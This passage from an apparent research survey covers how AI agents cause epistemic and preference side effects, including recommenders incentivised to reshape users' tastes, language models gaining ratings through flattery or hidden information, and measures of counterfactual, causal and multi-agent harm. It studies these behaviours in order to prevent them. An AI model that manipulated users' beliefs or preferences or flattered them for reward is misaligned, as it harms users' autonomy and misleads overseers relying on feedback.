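An agent can harm people by giving them false beliefs or changing what they want. Designers find these harms harder to prevent than physical damage because nobody can directly observe another person's beliefs or preferences.

### Epistemic side effects

Klassen and colleagues divide epistemic side effects, which are unrequested changes in what someone knows or believes, into three kinds:

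- *False beliefs*: An agent can give out false information, do something that others misinterpret, or change the world without their noticing.
- *Ignorance*: A robot that moves things around can leave people with no idea where they are.
- *Harmful true beliefs*: Suppose Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed during a pandemic. If his virtual assistant tells him that it is open, he may go there and catch the disease.

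The original considerate reward can miss such harms because its value functions give one value to each state. If the robot has moved the plates, a student who watched goes straight to them, while one who didn't watch needs more steps, although the state of the kitchen is the same for both. A student's value therefore depends on two things: the history $h$ of what she has observed and done, which determines how she will act, and the state $s$, which determines what happens when she does. Klassen and colleagues replaced $V(s)$ with a value function over both, so that when the robot finishes, it receives the extra reward

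$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\big[V(h,s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the state it leaves behind and $P$ gives the probability of each value function the person might have.

#### Five kitchens

The experiment compared three robots in a simulated kitchen where the person cannot see into closed cupboards or watch the robot work. The first robot ignored the person. The second used the considerate reward but assumed she could see everything, and the third took account of what she had seen. The table shows how many points the person lost because of each robot.

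| What the person does | Robot ignores her | Robot assumes she sees everything | Robot accounts for what she has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Looks for dishes, in both cupboards if necessary | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Looks for utensils, in both cupboards if necessary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C. Looks for dishes in their usual cupboard only | Cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| D. Crosses a wet floor that has a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
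| E. Passes a cupboard with expired food in it | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first three kitchens, each robot needed the utensils and dishes for its cooking. The first robot left everything in the corner cupboard, which was quickest. The second left everything in the right-hand cupboard, where someone who could see inside would reach it soonest. The third gave up 4 points to put each item back where the person expected it. In kitchen D, it lost 2 points by taking a detour to avoid knocking over the sign, and in kitchen E it used one more step to close the cupboard door.

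The robot's caring coefficient was high, at 4.01, and the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand. In C, her real policy was simpler than any the robot had considered, but putting things back still worked. This is weak evidence that the method can work even when some of its assumptions about how people search are wrong.

The method counts a false belief only if it lowers the person's return. For example, a robot that tells a student everyone enjoyed her soup, when they all hated it, receives no penalty if she never acts on it. The formula also doesn't describe beliefs explicitly, so it is difficult to represent a person whose goal is to find something out. Keeping beliefs constant would not be a good substitute, because people should change their minds when the world changes. Klassen and colleagues also point out that some false beliefs are acceptable, giving the example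 of parents who tell their children about the tooth fairy.

#### Planning with preferences about beliefs

A planner can represent beliefs directly. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, let a designer state which beliefs a plan should preferably bring about. For example, a robot might move an object to the kitchen and prefer that Bob knows where it is but Alice does not. They tested four types of preference about another agent and a statement:

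- *truth*: the statement is true and the other agent believes it;
- *misconception*: the other agent believes it although it is false;
- *oblivious*: the other agent does not believe that it is false;
- *conscious*: the other agent believes it, whether or not it is true.

All four concern what the acting agent thinks others believe, and the agent may be mistaken. The method turns "Bob believes the pan is in the kitchen" into an ordinary fact that a planner can track, then turns the preferences into penalties, as the planners that protect other agents' goals do.

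In one problem, four agents could move around and share secrets. The planner found a 4-action plan when it considered only the goal. With preferences for true beliefs added, it found an 11-action plan that satisfied 15 preferences, out of a maximum of 16 that a single plan could satisfy. With eight agents, it satisfied 37 out of a possible 64 within its 30-second time limit, although better plans existed. The researchers did not report how many true beliefs the ordinary plans would have produced, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A deceptive designer can also use the method, simply by giving misconceptions a positive weight.

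### Why agents gain by changing what people want

Preferences are harder to protect than beliefs because there are no facts to compare them with. An agent rewarded for satisfying people also has a reason to change their preferences. Suppose students rate every meal the robot cooks and give its usual meals 6 points. If it oversalts ten meals, they rate those at 4, but then they get used to the salt and give every later meal 9. The robot loses 20 points over the ten meals and then gains 3 per meal, so by the seventh meal after those ten, its total is higher than if it had never changed the food.

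Shortening an agent's planning horizon can reduce its incentive to change people's preferences, but it does not always help. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which raises clicks today but makes users trust the system less later. A recommender that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can take the lost trust into account. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

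### Penalising preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that before deploying a recommender, designers estimate how it would change its users' preferences. Recommenders have the same incentive as the salting robot because some tastes are easier to serve. There may be more content for those tastes, or the people who have them may click more often or more predictably.

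Their method works as follows:

1. Collect records of what existing recommenders showed each user and what the user chose.
2. Train a neural network to infer the user's preferences from this history. Nobody can observe the preferences, so the network learns to infer ones that predict the user's next choice under an assumed rule for how people choose.
3. Let the new recommender pick items for a simulated user, predict the user's choice, add it to the history and repeat.

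The designer decides which shifts are suspicious by comparing them with "safe" ones. Carroll and colleagues used two baselines, which resemble those of the early impact penalties. One is the user's *initial preferences*, and the other is the user's *natural preferences*, the ones they would have developed without the recommender. No data exist on users without a recommender, so Carroll and colleagues approximated natural preferences with a recommender that shows items at random.

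Let $x_t$ be the item the user chooses at time $t$, written as a list of numbers, and let $u_t$ be their current preferences. Engagement is the product $x_t\cdot u_t$, which is high if the item matches the preferences. The penalised recommender maximises

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[x_t\cdot u_t+\nu_1\,x_t\cdot u_0+\nu_2\,x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{nat}}\big]$$

where $u_0$ are the initial preferences, $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ are the natural ones, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights. An item therefore earns the full reward only if the user would also have liked it under the two baselines. For example, if preferences are directions on a circle, a recommender might move a user from 130 to 270 degrees and then show items at 270. Engagement is 1 by the user's new preferences but −0.77 by the old ones.

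The experiments used simulated users like this. Their preferences started near 130 degrees, and they chose more predictably in some other parts of the circle. The table gives total engagement, judged by each set of preferences, with all three terms weighted equally.

| Engagement judged by | One step ahead, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | One step ahead, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
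| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender had the highest engagement because it drove users into one region of the circle. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced current engagement by about 30%, a significant loss for a company that earns money from clicks.

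These recommenders learned directly from the simulated users. When the researchers trained recommenders on the neural network's predictions instead, the penalised one still scored far higher on the three measures together (15.52) than the unpenalised one (3.36). The network overestimated the unpenalised recommender's score, at 7.17, but ranked the two correctly.

The simulation favours the method because Carroll and colleagues chose users whom a long-term recommender would have an incentive to manipulate. Real people change their minds for many more reasons, and a random feed only roughly approximates life without a recommender. The penalty also discourages good changes, such as discovering a love of chamber music through the system, because they too move the user away from both baselines.

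### Removing the incentive to change people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, took a different approach. Instead of penalising the agent for changing people's preferences, they arranged that it gains nothing by doing so. Let $U(a,Z)$ be the agent's return when it takes action $a$ and people's preferences are $Z$. Let $Z_a$ be the preferences that result from $a$, and $Z_{\bar a}$ those that would result from a default action $\bar a$. The two objectives are

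$$\text{ordinary: }\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,Z_a)\big],\qquad\text{path-specific: }\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

The path-specific objective leaves out any reward that reaches the agent through a change in people's preferences. The salting robot would calculate its ratings as if the students' tastes were what they would have been with normal cooking. It would predict 4 points for every salty meal, however many it served, and would stop oversalting.

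The method suits what Farquhar and colleagues call *delicate* parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. Their simplest example concerns a person's position rather than their preferences. An agent's task is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but someone is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its return as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

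If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful because the agent adapts to changes it had no reason to cause. But the objective doesn't make the agent help the person out of the water.

An agent with no incentive to change people may still change them by accident. In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in their preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues thought political views might be fairly stable because people already face influences from many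 directions, but they could not prove it. Experiments alone also cannot determine what $Z_{\bar a}$ would have been over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

### Which preferences should judge the change?

The methods above favour the preferences people start with or would have had anyway. Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether either should take priority. In their example, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or defeat the purpose of her earlier request.

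They modelled such cases with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, in which an action can change the person's reward function as well as the state. In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Each step of this is worth −100 to Bob as he is now and 100 to the conspiracy theorist he would become. Suppose showing nothing is worth 0 to both, one step of exposure converts him, and one step without it changes him back.

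If the assistant plans for three steps and scores each by Bob's preferences at the time, showing conspiracy theories throughout totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him. If it scores every step by his initial preferences, the same plan totals −300, so it shows him nothing. The table applies all eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared.

| Preferences that judge each step | Bob starts uninterested | Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
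|---|---|---|
| His preferences at the time | Always show | Always show |
| His final preferences | Always show | Always show |
| His initial preferences | Never show | Always show |
| Those he would have had at the time without the system | Never show | Show once, then stop |
| His preferences at the time, if the system may not alter how they develop | Never show | Never show |
| His preferences at the time, if the system ignores the future | Never show | Always show |
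| One set chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| All the preferences he could have, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Never show | Never show |

Serving Bob's initial preferences gives the intuitive answer when he starts uninterested, but it keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one. It can also lead a person to abandon those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he became one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though this loses 10 points per step when scored by his new preferences.

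Optimizing for people's final preferences gives an agent the most freedom to manipulate them, because their earlier objections don't count. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

The last objective in the table is their own proposal. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if

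$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

where $\theta$ is any set of preferences the person could come to have, $EU_\theta$ is the expected return judged by it, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among these policies, the agent picks one that no other improves on for some $\theta$ without making it worse for another. This allows cookery lessons that a student would value both before and after taking them. But the more a person's possible selves disagree, the fewer policies qualify, until only inaction is left. All eight objectives either allowed undesirable influence or were too cautious to be useful in some settings.

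### Persuasion, teaching and manipulation

Bob's payoffs alone do not show that converting him is wrong. Piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves could have the same payoffs, and many people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may depend on facts that the mathematical model leaves out.

An AI agent can change people's beliefs and preferences through teaching, persuasion or manipulation. Teaching gives people knowledge or skills that they can check and use for their own purposes. Persuasion promotes a particular conclusion, but openly and with reasons that people can reject. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. A robot that explains to students how salt affects flavour is teaching them. If it argues that they should try saltier food, it is persuading them, and if it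 secretly adds a little more salt to their food every week, it is manipulating them. The students may end up with the same tastes in each case, so a penalty on the size of the change would treat all three alike.

The line between manipulation and legitimate influence is not sharp. Someone can manipulate people by choosing which true facts to tell them, and philosophers still disagree about which changes in values are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues suggested that reward functions could also evaluate the change from one set of preferences to another. Students could then accept lessons about salt but object to the secret method, even if they like the result.

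### Evidence from language models

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how conversations with AI assistants affect people's beliefs, values and actions. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. This differs from empowerment measured in bits.

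For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might be misled about which species live there, be pressured into ranking the economy above nature, or submit an AI-drafted comment that does not express their view. Changing behaviour or losing a skill does not count by itself. A person who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

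The study used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. People's real values rarely appear in a transcript, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a delusion. It also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting a message that the AI had written.

| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations |
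|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |

At this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Rates also varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

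Assistants distorted beliefs mainly by agreeing with users, and seldom by inventing facts. Many users asked for verdicts on other people or for complete messages to send. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. This supports the concern about judging by final preferences, because training on such ratings could reward the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues add that people may sometimes really want to defer to the AI. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the assistants, the users or the kinds of feedback had changed.

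These figures could be too high or too low. An assistant that confirms a delusion may not have strengthened it, and there was no comparison group to show what users would have believed otherwise. But people who never notice they were misled show no sign of regret, and most users who had adopted distorted beliefs continued to express them.

#### Experiments on influence

Experiments can show more clearly that a conversation caused a change. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. The model argued for one side or the other, or had no instruction to steer them. Opinions moved in favour of feminism even when the model had no such instruction, a clear example of influence that nobody requested.

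Flattery and similar behaviour occurred in nearly all of these conversations and affected how people experienced them, but were not associated with changes of opinion. This is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding about agreement, because an assistant that agrees with someone may make them more certain of a view they already hold, and a measure of changed opinions could miss this.

Researchers have also found effects on values, but it is unclear how long these last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports experiments in which the changes persisted and were limited to particular moral domains. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that using language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards a personal focus.

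An AI system's influence may also grow with use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains power over events as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose a user loses 100 points each time they follow a piece of bad advice. A new user who follows one such piece in ten loses an average of 10 points per piece. If the same user later follows nine in ten, the average loss rises to 90, although the advice is no worse. A safety test of single answers before launch would not detect this increase.

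In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) extend the concern to society's shared knowledge, as AI systems increasingly produce and select what people read. They recommend that people be able to check these systems' claims and trace where information came from, and they propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to think without AI.

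In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore consistently linked their continued use to feeling more capable of acting for themselves. Such reports are good evidence of why people keep using chatbots, and an assistant that discouraged all reliance would take away something users value. The reports are weaker evidence that users' beliefs and choices remain their own, because a person whose preferences have shifted judges the result by the new preferences.

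## Deciding which changes the agent caused, 2022 to 2026

Suppose a robot parks in a hospital corridor and a visitor reaches her ward 20 seconds late. Getting around the robot takes her 5 seconds. A nurse who stops to look at the robot blocks her way for the other 15. The visitor also spends a minute on the phone.

An inaction baseline avoids penalizing the robot for the phone call, because the visitor would have taken it anyway. But it doesn't separate the robot's part in the delay from the nurse's, because the nurse would have walked on if the robot had not been there. A designer can penalize the robot for all 20 seconds, or hold the nurse's behaviour fixed and penalize the robot for only 5.

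The choice affects where the robot parks. In a nearby alcove, it would delay the visitor by 8 seconds, but the nurse wouldn't notice it. A robot penalized for the total delay parks in the alcove, which saves the visitor 12 seconds compared with the corridor. A robot penalized only for the direct delay stays in the corridor, where that delay is 5 seconds instead of 8. But counting the total also gives the robot a reason to control the nurse, for example by sounding an alarm to drive her away. Path-specific objectives remove that incentive, but a robot that ignored the nurse's reaction would choose the worse parking place.

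### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measured harm by how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken a default action. For an action $a$ in circumstances $x$ that led to outcome $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

where $\bar a$ is the default action, $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have had for the same person, and $U$ is that person's utility. The maximum with zero applies to each case separately, so a gain for one patient doesn't cancel a loss for another.

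The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Half of those it kills would have recovered without treatment.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who recover only because of the treatment | 30% | 40% |
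| Patients who die only because of the treatment | 0% | 10% |

If a patient's utility is 1 for recovery and 0 for death, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues proved that this follows from a general identity, in which $b$ is the benefit, defined like the harm but with the two utilities swapped:

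$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\bar a]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a]$$

Such an agent treats any extra harm as acceptable if it comes with an equal extra benefit. To prevent this, a designer can subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility. With $\lambda = 1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Another of their theorems covers changes in the environment. If the person's utility depends at least partly on the outcome, there is always some change in the outcome probabilities after which maximizing expected utility permits a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would be at least as good for the person on average and cause less expected harm. Under slightly stronger conditions, the same is true of every objective that considers only what happens and not what would have happened otherwise.

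The theorem is narrow, because an agent that maximizes exactly the person's utility can take a needlessly harmful action only if two actions tie, as the treatments do. A rule for breaking ties would be enough to prevent this. Near-ties are a bigger problem in practice. Richens and colleagues examined a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. A dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduced expected harm by 90% but the average effect by only 2%.

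Penalizing risk is a poor substitute for penalizing harm. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's $80 investment, whose return is uncertain but averages $100. The assistant can make a trade that adds $10 to the return, whatever the market does. An assistant penalized for the variance of the return never makes this trade. If the penalty is high enough, it reduces or cancels the investment instead, because the penalty counts market losses as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant penalized heavily enough for harm makes the trade.

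The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened to the same person. The two treatments have identical recovery rates, so the designer cannot tell from the rates alone which one kills people who would otherwise have lived. The designer needs a causal model or has to settle for an upper bound on the harm.

Under suitable assumptions, designers can also limit how often a system causes harm. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez studied systems that give people a shortlist of answers to choose from. Such a system harms someone who would have answered correctly alone but answers incorrectly with the shortlist. Using predictions from two studies with human participants, they found a trade-off between preventing this harm and improving accuracy.

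#### Leaving out harm that passes through others

Richens and colleagues also defined *path-specific* harm, which counts only some of the causal paths from an action to its outcome. The robot's total harm is 20 seconds of delay, but its direct harm is 5 seconds, calculated as if the nurse had stayed where she was.

The designer has to decide whether direct or total harm matters, because the causal structure does not determine this. Richens and colleagues give two examples that the same equations describe. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents another thief from stealing two. In the other, she shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Richens and colleagues judge the theft by its direct harm, so Alice harmed Bob, and the shooting by its total harm, so she did not harm him.

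### The causal account of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a default utility instead of a default action. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The person's utility is below the default, which is roughly what they could reasonably expect.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

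The harm is *strict* if the alternative would not have left the person even worse off.

The causal account's test for causation allows some facts to stay as they actually were. Suppose a robot parks in a corridor and delays a visitor, but if it had not parked there, a porter would have left a trolley there and delayed her just as long. The robot's total counterfactual harm is then zero. Under the causal account, the robot still harmed her, because she would have arrived on time if the robot had not been there and the trolley had still been absent, as it actually was. The path-specific version of counterfactual harm gives the same answer if the designer leaves out the robot's effect on the porter.

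The causal and counterfactual accounts disagree about how much harm the two treatments do. Suppose a doctor could give either treatment or none, and the default utility is that of recovery. In Richens and colleagues' model, 20% of patients die after either treatment, and four fifths of these would have recovered with the other one. Under the causal account, each treatment therefore harms 16% of patients. Under the counterfactual account, measured against no treatment, treatment 1 harms 0% and treatment 2 harms 10%.

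Richens and colleagues object that people normally compare a medicine with no treatment, not with the best choice for each patient. The causal account can give the same answer for treatment 1 if its model includes only two options, treatment 1 and no treatment, but then the verdict depends on which options the modeler includes.

Beckers and colleagues raise their own objection, using the case of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and whose patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the counterfactual harm is zero, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the right default for this question is no treatment, which gives a positive harm. Both accounts therefore depend on a well-chosen default.

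Counterfactual harm is easier to use as a penalty than the causal account, because an agent with a causal model needs to simulate only one alternative. The causal account requires a search through alternative actions and sets of facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that this search is intractable in general, but expect most models of harm to be small. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they developed a way to measure the amount of harm.

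### Effects that work through other agents

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measured how much of an action's effect passes through particular agents. The calculation compares three situations. In the corridor, they are:

1. *The alternative*: The robot parks elsewhere, the nurse walks on, and there is no delay.
2. *What happened*: The robot parks in the corridor, the nurse stops, and the delay is 20 seconds.
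3. *A mixture*: The robot parks in the corridor, but the nurse behaves as she would have in the alternative. The delay is 5 seconds.

The effect through the nurse is the difference between the last two, which is 15 seconds. Any other agents act in the mixture as they actually did.

#### A simulated hospital

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure in a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An AI agent recommends one of eight treatments in each round, and a simulated clinician can override it. In runs where the patient died, the researchers found 9,197 alternative decisions, each of which would have given at least an 80% chance of success on its own.

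Many of the AI agent's alternative actions would have worked largely by changing what the clinician did. At a trust level of 0.6, where 1 means the clinician never overrides the AI, the effect through the clinician was above 0.75 for nearly 40% of these actions. It fell to zero at full trust, as it should, because a clinician who never intervenes cannot transmit any effect. An older path-specific measure was sometimes positive even at full trust.

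The method assumes that chance factors rank the possible outcomes in the same order whatever anyone does. In a separate test with a known true model, a wrong assumption about this order could cause large errors. In the sepsis simulation, the overall pattern was similar under several orders.

#### When the parts don't add up

"Holding the nurse fixed" can mean two things. Suppose the corridor is narrower, so that the robot alone would delay the visitor by 5 seconds and the nurse alone by 3, but together they delay her by 20. The visitor would have saved 15 seconds if the nurse had walked on, and 17 if the nurse had still stopped but the robot had been elsewhere. These savings total 32 seconds, which is more than the whole delay.

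Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, proved a decomposition that always adds up. Let $D(r,n)$ be the delay when the robot is parked ($r=1$) or elsewhere ($r=0$), and the nurse stops ($n=1$) or walks on ($n=0$). For the corridor, it is

$$D(1,1)-D(0,0)=\underbrace{D(1,1)-D(1,0)}_{\text{through the nurse: }15}+\underbrace{D(1,0)-D(0,0)}_{\text{the rest: }5}$$

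The path-specific harm of Richens and colleagues instead keeps the nurse's action fixed at what she actually did, which gives a direct harm of 17. A designer should use 5 to hold the robot responsible only for the harm it would have caused the visitor if the nurse had not reacted.

In one simulated sepsis case, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given the patient an 82% chance of successful treatment. About 54% of this effect came through the patient's condition and 46% through later decisions by the clinician and the AI. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses should receive 73.5% of the blame, rather than all of it, for not overriding the AI.

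### A person's free choice comes in between

The nurse chose to stop, which may seem to reduce the robot's responsibility. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people judge chains of actions that involve a human and an AI system. About 160 participants each read one of three stories in which an AI system with a human user hacked bank accounts, then rated cause and blame from 0 to 100.

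| Who chose the goal and the method | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the method | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants assigned more responsibility to whoever chose the harmful method, even if the other party carried it out. But in another study with the roles swapped, where the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking, participants judged the human as the greater cause whether the AI or the human had chosen that method. Adding the AI's developer to the story reduced the user's rating as a cause but not the AI's.

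These results describe people's intuitions about a deliberate crime, which is very different from a nurse glancing at a robot. They are also a poor guide for setting a penalty, because a robot that discounted any harm brought about through a human choice would have no reason to use the alcove.

None of the methods above treats free choices as special. Total counterfactual harm is 20 seconds and direct harm is 5 seconds, whether the nurse stops out of curiosity or deliberately blocks the visitor. Under the causal account, the robot harmed the visitor in both cases. Agent-specific effects show that 15 seconds of the delay came through the nurse's action, but not who is responsible for them. Whether the nurse's action was predictable is a better test for counting those seconds than whether it was free. If nurses usually stop to look at parked robots, the designer should count the 15 seconds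 when the robot chooses where to park, but there is little reason to do so if one nurse blocks the corridor out of spite.

### The agent fails to help

Suppose the visitor is lost and the robot could save her a minute by showing her the way. If the default action is to carry on with its work, ignoring her causes no counterfactual harm. But if the hospital bought the robot to guide visitors, the default is to help, and ignoring her causes harm because she loses a minute.

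The causal account makes the same distinction through the default utility. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. This harms a waiter in the United States, who can expect a tip, but not one in a European country where tips are unusual. Agent-specific effects don't make this distinction, because they measure the difference help would have made whether or not anyone owed it.

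The causal account can go wrong when other people would have reacted to the help. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. Under the causal account, the officer harmed him, because a rescue would have succeeded if the first sharpshooter had still held fire. Total counterfactual harm is zero, which is more plausible because the officer could not have saved him.

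### "Do nothing" has no clear meaning

As with impact penalties, the result depends on what counts as inaction. If the default is for the robot to stay parked where it is, parking there causes no counterfactual harm, even though the visitor is 20 seconds late. If the robot would otherwise have been in its charging bay, the harm is the 20-second delay. Agent-specific effects also depend on which alternative is used for comparison.

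The causal account needs no default action, but the same problem arises in choosing which options the model includes. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car approaches a stationary car and swerves into a fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. Continuing straight would have injured him more. If these were the only options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered to safety. If he is right and the model includes this option, the car strictly harmed him.

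Another solution is to compare the agent's move with the one a rule prescribes, instead of with inaction. In *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) give each agent a prescribed move that represents the norms of the situation. They then measure how much the agent's actual move reduces what others can feasibly do, compared with the prescribed move. Suppose a robot must keep to the wall, which would leave a visitor six possible moves. If the robot's actual move leaves the visitor only four, it has removed a third of them. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends this metric to groups, because an agent that has no influence on its own may still help to block someone's path.

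Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, compare an outcome with the best one that all the agents could have achieved together. In their example, two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If both had braked, there would still have been a 12% chance that neither could stop, so the cars are responsible for only the remaining 88%.

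This standard is demanding for a parked robot, because there is almost always somewhere better to park. A prescribed move is more practical. Someone still has to choose the rule, as researchers who study bystanders have to choose a reference policy for the assistant. But a hospital can announce its rule before the robot delays anyone.

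## Harm from many agents that each do little, 2024 to 2026

Suppose three cleaning robots work near a pond, and each must get rid of 3 litres of dirty water. If more than 5 litres reach the pond in a day, the fish die, which counts as a loss of 12 points. A robot scores 2 points more by pouring its water into the pond than by carrying it to a treatment tank.

If all three robots pour, 9 litres reach the pond and the fish die. One robot's 3 litres would not have killed them, but if any one robot had held back, the 6 litres from the other two still would have. With an inaction baseline, each robot's penalty for killing the fish is therefore zero, so all three keep pouring. Together they gain 6 points and cause a loss of 12.

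The same penalty is too high when only two robots pour. Either could have saved the fish by not pouring, so each gets the full 12-point penalty. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids both errors. To calculate it, suppose the robots start pouring one at a time. Each robot's penalty is the loss it adds when it starts, averaged over every possible order.

| Robots that pour | Litres in the pond | Loss | Charge per pouring robot, individual effect | Charge per pouring robot, Shapley value |
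|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 4 |

When all three robots pour, the second to start always kills the fish. Each robot is second in a third of the orders, so each loses 4 points. That is more than the 2 points it saves by pouring, so it has a reason to stop.

### Dividing a joint penalty

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method for reducing the harm that robots cause together when each causes little or none alone. Its main example is a warehouse where several robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at once and block it for human workers. Each robot's movements and task reward depend only on its own state and actions, so it could plan alone if there were no side effects, but the penalty for side effects, $R_N$, depends on what all the robots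 do.

The robots put their tasks first and reduce side effects second. A *slack* $\delta$ sets how much of its expected task reward a robot may give up for the second aim. In each state $s$, it may choose only from the actions

$$\{a:\;\max_{a'}Q_1(s,a')-Q_1(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,\delta\}$$

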